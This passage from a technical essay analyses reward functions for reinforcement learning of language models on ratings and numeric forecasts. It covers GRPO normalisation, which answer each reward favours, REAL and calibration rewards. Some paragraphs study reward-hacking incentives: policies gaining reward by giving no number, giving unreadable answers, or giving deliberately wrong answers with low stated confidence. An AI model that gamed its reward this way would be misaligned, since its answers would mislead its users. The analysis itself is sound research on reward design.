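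How much a model's sampled predictions vary depends on the item and on how far training has gone. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Hawkeye*, trained a model to rate image quality from 1 to 5 with the exponential reward, and found that its sampled scores clustered tightly for some images and scattered widely for others. On the tightly clustered images, even a continuous reward differs little between samples.

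Training tends to concentrate a model's outputs on fewer answers. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, trained models to write out numerical predictions digit by digit, with negative squared error as the reward. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how spread out its answers are, fell by more than half. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that when a model was trained to operate a phone's screen, groups with equal or nearly equal rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more common. In the transit experiments, however, entropy fell in almost all runs with a Llama model but rose in about a third of the runs with Qwen models.

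No formula can create variation among identical answers, so the remaining option is to change the answers. Hao and colleagues replaced some low-reward answers with the true value or a high-reward reference answer. In the example, replacing one of the eight 3s with a 4 would create a training signal in favour of 4, where before there was none. On a task of estimating people's ages from photographs, this step lowered the average error from 4.17 to 4.02 years. The gain is small, and the method departs from policy gradient theory, which averages over answers the policy itself produced. But if the policy has almost stopped producing the right answer, the alternative is to wait for it to appear.

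### Errors without a floor

On a 1-to-5 scale, rewarding an error of $e$ with $1 - e/4$ or with $-e$ has the same effect under GRPO, because adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the normalised advantages unchanged. The lack of a lower bound on $-e$ matters for quantities with a long tail, such as the disruptions in the transit data, which had a median length of 13 minutes and a maximum of 3,752.

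Suppose a policy guesses 10 minutes in half of its rollouts and 40 in the other half, for both a 13-minute disruption and the 3,752-minute one. If the algorithm subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the standard deviation, each item's weight in the update depends on how much its rewards differ across rollouts.

| Reward | Gap between the two guesses, 13-minute item | Gap, 3,752-minute item |
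| --- | --- | --- |
| $-e$ | 24 | 30 |
| $-e^2$ | 720 | 223,620 |

With squared error, the long disruption has about 310 times the weight of the short one, even though the model makes the same badly wrong guesses for both. A few such items can determine the direction of the update for a whole batch. Absolute error is much milder. It produces the same imbalance only when the guesses spread out more on long disruptions, for example from one hour to ten.

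GRPO removes this imbalance by dividing by the standard deviation, so the better guess gets +1 and the worse one −1 in all four cases. Chen and colleagues trained models to predict the memory use and running time of programs with ReMax, which subtracts the reward of the model's most likely answer but does not divide by the standard deviation. They transformed the target values to follow a standard normal distribution, which brings extreme values closer to the rest, and set a floor of −50 on the reward, which limits the effect of extreme predictions. The floor takes effect only at an error of about seven standard deviations, but a model that writes a number with an exponent can make such an error by getting one digit wrong.

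Normalising rewards within each group limits the effect of an extreme group on the rest of the batch, but one extreme answer can still hide the differences between the other answers in its group. Suppose seven predictions for the 13-minute disruption have errors of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 12 minutes, and the eighth prediction is 4,000 minutes. Under $-e$, the eighth answer inflates the standard deviation so much that an error of 1 minute gets a normalised reward of +0.38 and an error of 12 minutes gets +0.37. With a linear reward that stops falling at an error of 30 minutes, they get +0.73 and −0.48.

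Leaving out the floor seems to do little harm in practice when advantages are normalised. Fang and colleagues warn that using raw errors as the reward can make gradients erratic and cause training to collapse, but in their comparison it reduced the share of predictions within five minutes by only 2.9% relative to the shaped reward. *LongR* (2026) tested a floor on a different kind of reward, which was used for answering questions about long documents and could fall without limit. Setting the floor at −1 raised the overall score from 36.23 to 36.98.

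An unbounded reward also needs a value for answers that contain no readable number. Fang and colleagues treated these answers as errors of size $d$, the tolerance. With $d = 30$, an unreadable answer receives −30 and a guess that misses by 40 minutes receives −40, so on hard items the policy would get a higher reward by writing no number. The models do not seem to have learned to do this, since the share of readable answers rose to 100% in most runs. Under the bounded rewards, an unreadable answer receives 0, which is never more than a guess receives.

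### Reach and precision

If the reward falls to a floor of 0 at an error of 10 minutes, a policy gets no gradient from an item when all its guesses miss by more than that, just as under exact match. A wider tolerance can provide a gradient on these items, but it spreads the reward over a larger range of errors, so small differences near the target change the reward less.

A linear reward that falls to zero at an error of $d$ minutes can give different advantages depending on $d$. For eight predictions that miss by 1, 4, 12, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, $d = 10$ gives the two best answers advantages of +2.14 and +1.24, and the other six −0.56 each. With $d = 60$, the two best get +1.36 and +1.17, and the rest range from +0.67 for the 12-minute error to −1.70 for the 50-minute one. The wider tolerance ranks all eight answers, but it reduces the gap between errors of 1 and 4 minutes from 0.90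 to 0.19. If all eight errors were below 10 minutes, the two widths would give identical advantages, because normalisation cancels the difference in scale. The width therefore matters most early in training and on difficult items, when many answers fall outside the narrower tolerance.

The transit experiments show this trade-off. With a Llama model and an exponent of 2, widening the tolerance from 10 to 30 minutes lowered the average error by 2.9%, but also the share of predictions within five minutes by 11.3%. Keeping the tolerance at 10 minutes and reducing the exponent from 2 to 0.5 lowered the average error by 9.2% and the share within five minutes by 7.4%. How far the reward extends cannot explain this second result, because both rewards end at 10 minutes and the one with the lower exponent is steeper near the target. Part of the explanation may be that, when the policy is unsure how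 long a disruption will last, the answer with the highest expected reward differs between the two exponents.

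## Which answer does each reward favour when the truth is uncertain?

So far the essay in the running example has had one true rating, 4, but another teacher might have given it a 3, and the policy cannot determine from the essay whose mark the reward will use. Other targets are uncertain because the input lacks relevant information. Fang and colleagues describe a New York roadwork alert that went out at 1:08 AM and announced a detour until 5 AM, although the all-clear came only at 9:23 AM. In such cases a policy can at best learn how likely each value is. It still has to give one number, and which number scores highest on average depends on the reward. Two policies trained on the same data under different rewards can therefore end up with different answers, however long training lasts.

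### Mode, median and mean

Let $a$ be the policy's answer and $Y$ the gold rating, which takes each value $y$ with probability $p(y)$ given everything the policy can read. The best answer is the one with the highest reward averaged over $Y$.

Under exact match, the expected reward of $a$ is simply $p(a)$. The best answer is the most probable value, or mode.

A linear reward is highest where the expected absolute error is lowest. Raising the answer from $a$ to $a+1$ adds one to the error whenever $Y \le a$ and takes one off whenever $Y > a$, so the expected error changes by

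$$P(Y \le a) - P(Y > a) = 2P(Y \le a) - 1.$$

Raising the answer $a$ increases the expected reward as long as $P(Y \le a)$ is below one half. The best answer is therefore the median, the first value at which this probability reaches one half.

For a squared reward, write $\mu$ for the mean of $Y$ and split the error into $(a-\mu) + (\mu - Y)$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-Y)^2\big] = (a-\mu)^2 + 2(a-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[\mu - Y] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu-Y)^2\big] = (a-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

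because $\mathbb{E}[\mu - Y]$ is zero. The policy has no influence on the variance, so the best answer is the mean, or the nearest integer to it if the policy must give an integer.

These are old results in statistics. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) uses them to argue that a request for a forecast is meaningful only if the forecaster is told in advance either the scoring function or which feature of the distribution to report. In the second case, the scoring function should favour that feature. Many scoring functions favour the mean, but squared error is the only one, up to a constant factor, that depends only on the error. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching, 2021) notes that, for whole-number outcomes, exact match is essentially the only score that always favours the mode. Any partial credit for near misses can therefore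 move the best answer away from the mode.

### An item on which raters disagree

Suppose that 45% of raters give an item a 1, 10% give it a 2, 10% a 3, 10% a 4, and 25% a 5. The reward compares the policy's answer with the rating of one rater drawn at random. The formulas from the previous section give the following expected rewards.

| Answer | Exact match (share of raters) | Tiered | Tolerance band, $d = 2$ | Linear | Squared |
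| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.500 | 0.55 | 0.600 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.35 | 0.400 | 0.463 |
| Best answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The mean rating is 2.6, so the squared reward favours 3, which only one rater in ten chose. The advantage of answering 3 is never being more than two grades off. Under the tiered reward and the tolerance band, 3 is the worst answer on the scale, because so few raters gave a rating within one grade of it.

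The tiered reward is graded but still favours the mode here. For the large group of raters who gave a 1, an answer of 2 would earn half credit, while an answer of 1 earns full credit. The tolerance band favours 2, as the linear reward does, but for a different reason. Gneiting shows that a band favours the midpoint of whichever interval of its width holds the most probability. Here that interval is 1 to 3, which holds 65%. With other distributions, that midpoint can be far from the median.

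The settings of a smooth reward also affect which answer it favours. For this item, the shaped reward with a tolerance of 4 favours 1 at an exponent of 0.5, 2 at an exponent of 1 and 3 at an exponent of 2. The Gaussian reward favours 1 when its width $s$ is 0.5 or 1, but it favours 2 when $s = 2$ and 3 when $s = 4$. A designer who widens the curve so that fewer groups give no training signal may also change the answer the policy learns.

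Splits like this occur in human ratings. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) studied ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic language and defined an Opposition Index to measure how far an item's raters hold opposing views. Predicted and observed variance had a moderate positive correlation, but the items with the most opposed ratings were harder to predict, and models often underestimated the opposition.

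### What training does with a split

A policy that maximises any of these rewards gives the same number every time, even when some raters answer 1 and others answer 5, so its samples don't show the disagreement. This is because the expected reward of a policy that varies its answer is a weighted average of the rows in the table, which cannot exceed the best row. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves a similar result for squared rewards on stated probabilities.

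Some indirect evidence suggests that this happens. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason on tasks with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base. When asked what share of human raters would apply a label, the R1 models did better in only 18% of the comparisons on items with strong disagreement. When the models were asked for the most likely label and the researchers counted repeated samples, the R1 models were better at matching the majority in 62.5% of the comparisons. None of the models was trained on these ratings, and the two families differ in more than their reward, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

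Some training objectives add an entropy bonus, which keeps answers spread out. *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the known result that the best policy then outputs each answer with probability proportional to $\exp(R/\tau)$, where $R$ is the answer's expected reward and $\tau$ is the weight of the bonus. With the linear reward and $\tau = 0.1$, the best policy for the disputed item gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities of about 0.26, 0.33, 0.26, 0.12 and 0.03. This spread comes from the shape of the reward and does not resemble the raters' opinions, which peak at the two ends of the scale.

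GRPO can also change which answer is favoured, because it does not maximise the expected reward exactly. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in groups of two, the advantage is the sign of the difference between the rewards. If one rollout answers 2 and the other 3, the one closer to the rater's score gets +1 and the other −1, whether the reward is linear or squared. The 2 is closer for the 55% of raters who gave a 1 or a 2, so with groups of two even a squared reward moves the policy towards the median. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports a related bias for stated probabilities.

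### When the choice makes no difference

If every teacher would give the essay in the running example a 4, and the policy can learn to give that answer, all the rewards are highest at 4 and differ only in how they move the policy towards it. (The tolerance band with $d = 2$ is equally high at 3 and 5.) A policy that cannot tell some essays apart has to treat them alike. If those essays have different ratings, the rating is uncertain for the policy, even if nobody disputes any essay's rating.

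The mode, median and mean are also equal when the possible ratings are symmetric around a single peak. If 60% of teachers would give a 4, 20% a 3 and 20% a 5, every reward in the table favours 4. The rewards can favour different answers when the distribution is lopsided or has more than one peak.

With real models the differences may be small. In *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) changed how the final answer was chosen without retraining the models. They drew 16 samples from PaLM-2 models predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews and took the median, whereas ordinary decoding approximates the mode. The average error fell from 0.495 to 0.474 stars for the smallest model, from 0.301 to 0.285 for the middle one, and from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. They note that larger models' predictions are sometimes less spread out, so choosing the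 median over the mode makes less difference.

### One person's rating or the average opinion

Exact match is the right reward for predicting one person's rating if only an exact hit is useful, but a distance reward is better if a near miss is still useful. Telling the policy who the rater is usually helps more than the choice between these rewards, since 1, 2 and 3 are all poor predictions for someone who tends to give 5s. *PEBS* (2026) makes this point about learned reward models, where pooling ratings from people who use the scale differently fits the model to an average rater who matches none of them.

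An average opinion score calls for the mean. Ratings from single raters lead to it only under the squared reward, but the designer can also average the ratings before training. For the disputed item, the average over many raters is 2.6, which rounds to 3. With 3 as the gold rating, every reward in the table has its maximum at 3, including exact match. With the majority rating as the gold rating, every reward has its maximum at 1. The way a dataset combines its raters can thus matter more than the reward formula. (An average of a few raters is still noisy. For this item, an average of ten has a standard deviation of about 0.53.)

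The mean is also usually the right target for a prediction that will guide a choice. Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that choosing the option with the highest predicted median is typically worse than choosing the one with the highest predicted mean. The disputed item has a higher average rating than an item that every rater gives a 2, but the same median. The problem is most extreme for yes-or-no outcomes. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) shows that absolute loss then favours an answer of 0 whenever the probability of a yes is below one half, so probabilities of 1% and 49% get the same prediction.

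### Durations with a long tail

The answers that the rewards favour differ more for quantities such as transit delays. Suppose, as an illustration, that the logarithm of a given alert's duration follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the median duration is 13 minutes, as in the transit data. The best guess under each reward is then as follows.

| What the reward measures | Best guess in minutes |
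| --- | --- |
| Closeness to the single most likely duration | 4.8 |
| Within 5 minutes | 6.9 |
| Within 10 minutes | 11.1 |
| Within 30 minutes | 30.4 |
| Within a factor of two | 13.0 |
| Absolute error | 13.0 |
| Squared error | 21.4 |
| Absolute error divided by the true duration | 4.8 |

With the wide tolerance band, the best guess is slightly above 30 minutes, because a guess below 30 puts part of the band on negative durations. The best guess therefore depends more on the tolerance than on the train. A band that allows a factor of two in either direction avoids this. Gneiting describes a similar rule from survival analysis, where a prediction of two months counts as accurate if the patient dies between one and four months later. Dividing the error by the true duration, as percentage errors do, penalises mistakes on short disruptions heavily and so favours low guesses.

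The previous section did not explain why lowering the exponent from 2 to 0.5 changed the transit results. On this curve, with a tolerance of 10 minutes, the change lowers the best guess from about 8.8 minutes to about 7.5. This moves it further from the median and closer to the best guess for five-minute accuracy, so the average error should have risen slightly and five-minute accuracy should have improved. Fang and colleagues found the opposite on both measures, which suggests that the shift in the best guess does not explain their results, unless real alerts have quite different distributions.

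The comparison with conventional regression models fits the theory better. The regression models had the lowest average and squared errors, while the language model, which was rewarded only for guesses within a tolerance, improved five-minute accuracy by 35% over the strongest baseline. The two kinds of model differ in many other ways, so the reward may explain only part of the difference in results.

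Someone planning total replacement bus hours needs the mean, because means, unlike medians, can be added across disruptions. A rider who minds a minute of unexpected waiting three times as much as a minute of unnecessary detour needs a guess above the median. A penalty of three units for each minute of underestimate and one for each minute of overestimate favours the 75th percentile, which is about 25.5 minutes on this curve. The rewards compared in the previous section all treat underestimates and overestimates alike.

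### Are the steps on the scale equal?

A distance reward on a scale of 1 to 5 treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Minutes are equally spaced by definition, but equal spacing between grades is an assumption, since a grading guide defines the order of the grades and rarely the distances between them. Chung and colleagues restrict their distance-based objective to tasks where the distance between answers is meaningful.

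Suppose 1 means fail and 2 means pass, and the step between them is three times as large as each of the others. The five grades then have the values 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The disputed item has a mean of 3.7 on this scale, which is closest to 4, the value of grade 2, so the squared reward now favours grade 2 instead of grade 3. The median is still grade 2, because stretching the scale never changes which grade is in the middle. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) lists this as an advantage of the median over the mean.

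The linear reward is therefore the safer distance reward when the spacing between grades is in doubt, because its best answer does not depend on the spacing. The spacing still affects the advantages during training, since it determines how much more reward a near miss earns than a distant one. Exact match makes no assumption about spacing, but it also ignores the order of the grades. Quadratic weighted kappa, like the distance rewards, assumes equal steps between grades, so a good kappa score does not show that the steps are equal.

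### Hedging and ignoring the item

Under a squared reward, 3 is the best integer answer to the disputed item given what the policy can know, so a policy that answers 3 is not avoiding the question. The same policy should answer 4 for an essay that all teachers would give a 4. A policy that answers 3 for both has stopped using the content of the items. Both policies give the same answer to the disputed item, so telling them apart requires checking whether their predictions change when the evidence does.

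An average score can fail to distinguish an informed forecaster from an uninformed one if it rewards a different quantity from the one the informed forecaster reports. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean for the day. Another reported 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median minimises expected absolute error and the prices were so skewed that the mean was far above the median. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median scored 0.86. The mean minimises expected squared error, and on that measure the forecaster who reported it did much better than the constant forecast, with 5.07 against 7.61.

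## Can a model that outputs integers still receive a continuous signal?

For the disputed item above, the squared reward is highest at the mean rating of 2.6, but the best whole-number answer is 3. Whole-number answers also produce ties. Eight rollouts that end in 2 earn the same reward under every formula described so far, however differently they reasoned. Both limits come from scoring only the digit the model writes. Before writing it, the model assigns a probability to every digit, and these probabilities change smoothly during training. The trainer can score these probabilities directly, or ask the model to write a probability in its answer and score that.

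### The expected score

After reading an item $x$ and writing its reasoning $c$, the policy gives each digit $k$ a probability $\pi_\theta(k\mid x,c)$. The average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected score:

$$\hat y_\theta(x,c) = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,\pi_\theta(k\mid x,c).$$

Suppose two of the harsh policy's rollouts, A and B, both end in 2 for the essay with a gold rating of 4.

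| Rollout | Probability of 1 | of 2 | of 3 | of 4 | Expected score | Squared error of the digit | Squared error of the expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 4 | 2.89 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 1.86 | 4 | 4.58 |

A reward based on the written digit scores the two responses equally, while one based on the expected score favours A, whose reasoning led the model to put more probability on a higher grade. A group of eight responses that all answer 2 gave no gradient under any of the earlier rewards, but almost always gives one under this reward.

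In 2024, Lukasik and colleagues proposed the expected score, under the name RAIL, to improve a model's predictions without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues quote results from earlier papers for Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge. With the expected score, its average Pearson correlation with the gold ratings rose from 0.591 to 0.607. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation, which uses only rank order, rose from 0.576 to 0.598, but Kendall's, another rank measure, fell from 0.493 to 0.478.

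RAFT (Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning), a supervised method from 2025, moved the expected score into training. Its loss is the squared error of $\hat y$, computed after the reasoning supplied with the dataset, plus the usual supervised loss on that reasoning and the gold rating. TRACT trains a temporary model with RAFT, has it generate new reasoning for every item, and trains the final model with the same loss on the new reasoning and the original ratings. The final model therefore doesn't have to imitate the reasoning supplied with the dataset.

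### How REAL trains on it

REAL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps this kind of loss but samples fresh reasoning from the policy throughout training. The reward for a chain of reasoning is

$$r(\theta,x,c) = -\big(\hat y_\theta(x,c)-y^*\big)^2 + \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,c),$$

where $y^*$ is the gold rating and $\lambda$ sets the weight of a bonus for giving the gold digit a high probability. The REINFORCE derivation at the start assumed that the reward does not depend on the policy's weights, and this one does. The expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\,r(\theta,x,c)$ over all chains, and both factors now change with $\theta$. The product rule gives

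$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c\mid x) + \nabla_\theta r\,\big].$$

The reasoning term, $r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c\mid x)$, makes a chain more likely if it led to good digit probabilities. The prediction term, $\nabla_\theta r$, holds the chain fixed and adjusts the digit probabilities towards the gold rating, as supervised training would:

$$\nabla_\theta r = -2(\hat y_\theta - y^*)\,\nabla_\theta \hat y_\theta + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,c).$$

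For rollout A, the squared error in this term pushes the digits' raw scores, which softmax then turns into probabilities, by −0.44 for the 1, −0.56 for the 2, +0.71 for the 3 and +0.29 for the 4. The 3 gets the largest push because the size of the push grows with the probability a digit already has. With $\lambda = 1$, the bonus for the gold digit changes the totals to +0.41 for the 3 and +1.24 for the 4. The policy can therefore learn to prefer 4 from a rollout that wrote 2, whereas the earlier rewards needed a group that contained a 4.

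The bonus also corrects a weakness of the expected score. If the target is 4, a policy that splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5 has a squared error of zero, although it never writes 4. When raters disagree on an item, the bonus is highest on average if the digit probabilities match the shares of raters who chose each grade. These probabilities also minimise the average squared error, because their expected score equals the raters' mean grade, so the same policy is best for both parts of the reward. In principle, the policy's probabilities can then reflect the raters' disagreement, which training on sampled digits tends to erase.

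Zhang and colleagues sample 16 chains per item by default and apply their leave-one-out baseline only to the reasoning term. They multiply the prediction term by a weight $\beta$ of 0.01, whereas its weight in the exact gradient is 1.

### Squared error and correlation

Researchers often evaluate automated judges by their correlation with gold ratings. Correlation is defined only over a set of predictions, so it cannot serve directly as the reward for one rollout. Zhang and colleagues prove a lemma that connects correlation to squared error.

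Let $\mu(x,c)$ be the mean of the gold rating given the item and the reasoning. The lemma assumes that, once the item is known, the reasoning carries no further information about the gold rating. It also assumes that both $y^*$ and $\mu$ vary across items. Under these assumptions, any predictor has the same covariance with $y^*$ as with $\mu$, so

$$\rho(\hat y, y^*) = \rho(\hat y,\mu)\,\frac{\sigma_\mu}{\sigma_{y^*}},$$

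where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. The predictor has no influence on the last factor. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\rho(\hat y,\mu)$ reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when $\hat y = a\mu + b$ for some positive $a$. The predictor with the lowest squared error is $\mu$ itself, which has this form with $a=1$ and $b=0$, so it also has the highest possible correlation.

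The lemma concerns only the best predictor. Before a model reaches it, lowering the squared error does not necessarily raise the correlation. For example, if essays are spread evenly over the ratings 1 to 5, a judge that ranks them correctly but gives them evenly spaced scores from 1 to 2 has a correlation of 1 and a squared error of about 3.4. A judge that gives every essay roughly 3 has a lower squared error, about 2, but may have almost no correlation.

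### What REAL gained, and from what

Zhang and colleagues trained on Feedback Collection, about 100,000 responses with gold ratings from GPT-4, and tested on four benchmarks. One of these, Feedback Bench, closely resembles the training data. The results below are correlations multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four benchmarks.

On Qwen3-32B, the largest model, REAL reached a Pearson correlation of 71.0 and a Spearman correlation of 70.0, gains of 8.40 and 7.20 over the supervised baseline, RAFT. Because computing power was limited, RAFT was the only other model trained at this size, so these gains combine the effect of reinforcement with the effect of the new reward. Results on the smaller models separate the two effects. On Qwen3-8B, reinforcement with an exact-match reward reached 63.2 and REAL reached 67.0. REAL's advantage came from the three benchmarks that differ more from the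 training data, since on Feedback Bench it scored 92.0, below TRACT's 94.9.

Zhang and colleagues also tested on Mistral2-7B whether the size of the error alone explains the gain. They used ordinary reinforcement learning, with the negative squared error of the most probable digit as the reward. The table compares this run with their other experiments on the same model.

| Training | What the reward depends on | Does distance count? | Pearson | Spearman |
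| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRACT, REAL's starting point | No reinforcement | Yes | 63.2 | 62.2 |
| Exact match | The digit | No | 64.1 | 62.7 |
| Squared error | The digit | Yes | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| JEPO | Probability of the gold digit | No | 66.3 | 64.8 |
| REAL without the bonus ($\lambda=0$) | Expected score | Yes | 66.0 | 64.6 |
| REAL without the prediction term ($\beta=0$) | Expected score and gold digit's probability | Yes | 67.3 | 65.9 |
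| REAL | Expected score and gold digit's probability | Yes | 67.9 | 66.2 |

Replacing exact match with squared error on the digit did not help. Zhang and colleagues explain that the starting model was already strong, so many of its rollouts wrote the gold rating. Those rollouts all earned the same reward, whether the gold digit had a probability of 0.8 or 0.9. The result may not extend to a policy that rarely writes the gold rating, such as the harsh policy in the running example, because a distance reward gives that policy much more information. The test also covers only one model, one starting point and one form of distance reward.

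The JEPO row strengthens the case against distance. JEPO (Tang et al., 2025) rewards the log-probability of the gold digit, regardless of how far the other digits are from it. In a reimplementation by Zhang et al., it did about as well as REAL without the bonus, which relies on distance. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using probabilities instead of a single digit. Combining the two kinds of information added another point or two.

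Zhang and colleagues attribute REAL's success to combining a policy-dependent reward with the gradient that such a reward requires. Their results support the reward's contribution more strongly than the gradient's. Dropping the prediction term reduced performance by only 0.6 points, and giving it its exact weight of 1 lowered the Pearson correlation to 66.7, although it also lowered the average error.

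Another experiment suggests that the extra signal helps most in groups that already contain both right and wrong answers. With groups of 8, REAL reached 67.2 when the trainer kept only groups in which some rollouts, but not all, wrote the gold rating, and 65.5 when it kept every group. The discarded groups still provided a signal, since the expected scores within them differed. But in a group where every rollout writes 4, the expected scores may range only from 3.97 to 3.99, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages as large as they would be if the scores were far apart.

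### Asking for a probability

A model can also state its uncertainty in text. For a yes-or-no question, it writes a probability $q$, and the reward compares $q$ with the outcome $a$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A scoring rule is proper if the best number to state, on average, is the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, $(q-a)^2$, for which lower is better. If the true probability is $p$, its expected value is

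$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. Absolute error fails this test, since it favours 0 or 1.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the negative Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model read each question with earlier news headlines and stated a probability. This continuous reward can still be noisy, because well-calibrated forecasts of 90% score badly one time in ten.

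In training, an answer without a readable probability received a reward of −1, the lowest any forecast could receive and the same as a fully certain forecast that was wrong. In the evaluation, such an answer counted as a loss of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. If training had also used 0.25, an overconfident policy could have reduced its loss by giving unreadable answers. For example, a policy that predicts 100% for events that happen 60% of the time loses 0.40 on average, which is more than 0.25.

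A proper scoring rule did not prevent overconfidence under standard GRPO. Without extra safeguards, 39.3% of that model's forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100%, against 7.9% when Turtel and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation. The division can encourage overconfidence. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9, and the forecasts in a group of two rollouts are 0.9 and 1. If the event happens, the forecast of 1 scores better by 0.01. If it does not, the forecast of 1 scores worse by 0.19, so 0.9 scores better on average. But GRPO turns both gaps into advantages of +1 and −1, so the forecast of 1 gets the positive advantage nine times out of ten. Removing the division caused some answers to mix languages or lapse into broken sentences.

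Their best model used ReMax, which also leaves out the division, and averaged seven runs after training on about 110,000 questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| ReMax, seven runs | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened, with forecasts grouped by stated probability. Training improved both measures on 1,265 later questions, and the model did slightly better than o1 but still much worse than the market.

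*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with the same reward, including the −1 for invalid answers, to train agents that search the web and forecast the next day's events. Calibration improved over eight days of training, so overconfidence is not inevitable. However, this training was much shorter. Each model learned from roughly 2,600 questions, since there were 500 a day and about a third of the outcomes were unavailable in time.

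### A rating with a stated confidence

For a rating, the model can write its answer followed by the probability that the answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way with a method called RLCR. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = a - (q-a)^2.$$

An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns the highest expected reward when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. That reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the policy does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

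The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a policy can get a perfect score by always giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

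The relative weight of the two terms also matters. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward is $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half, so the model does better on hard questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer. On one dataset, this reward cut accuracy on hard questions from 21% to under 10%. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic score, which is proper but has no lower limit, creates the same incentive whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. Tan and colleagues prove that a proper reward of this type avoids the problem if a right answer stated with the lowest confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. Turtel and colleagues did not need this condition because their model could not influence the event it was forecasting.

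Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for a model trained with a correctness reward alone. The calibration comparison somewhat favours RLCR, since the other model was not trained to state a confidence. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the other model was right, had a calibration error of 0.07. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the other model, and slightly higher accuracy.

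For rating prediction, this reward adds a continuous signal about the model's confidence, but not about how far its rating is from the correct one. Two thirds of the harsh policy's groups contain no 4, the correct rating, so every rollout in them earns $-q^2$, where $q$ is the rollout's stated confidence. A rollout that answers 1 with a confidence of 0.3 earns −0.09, while one that answers 3 with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81. The rewards in such a group now differ, but the resulting update makes the worse rating more likely.

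### Probabilities over all the grades

To reward closeness too, the trainer can ask for a probability for every grade and use a rule that respects their order. The Brier score extends to several grades by adding up the squared errors, but it ignores the order. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares cumulative probabilities. Let $q_k$ be the probability stated for grade $k$, and $F_k$ the total for grades 1 to $k$. On a scale with $K$ grades and a gold rating of $y$,

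$$\text{Brier} = \tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(q_k - \mathbf 1[k=y]\big)^2, \qquad \text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(F_k - \mathbf 1[y\le k]\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. CRPS is an average of yes-or-no Brier scores for the questions "is the rating at most 1?", "at most 2?" and so on, and is therefore also proper.

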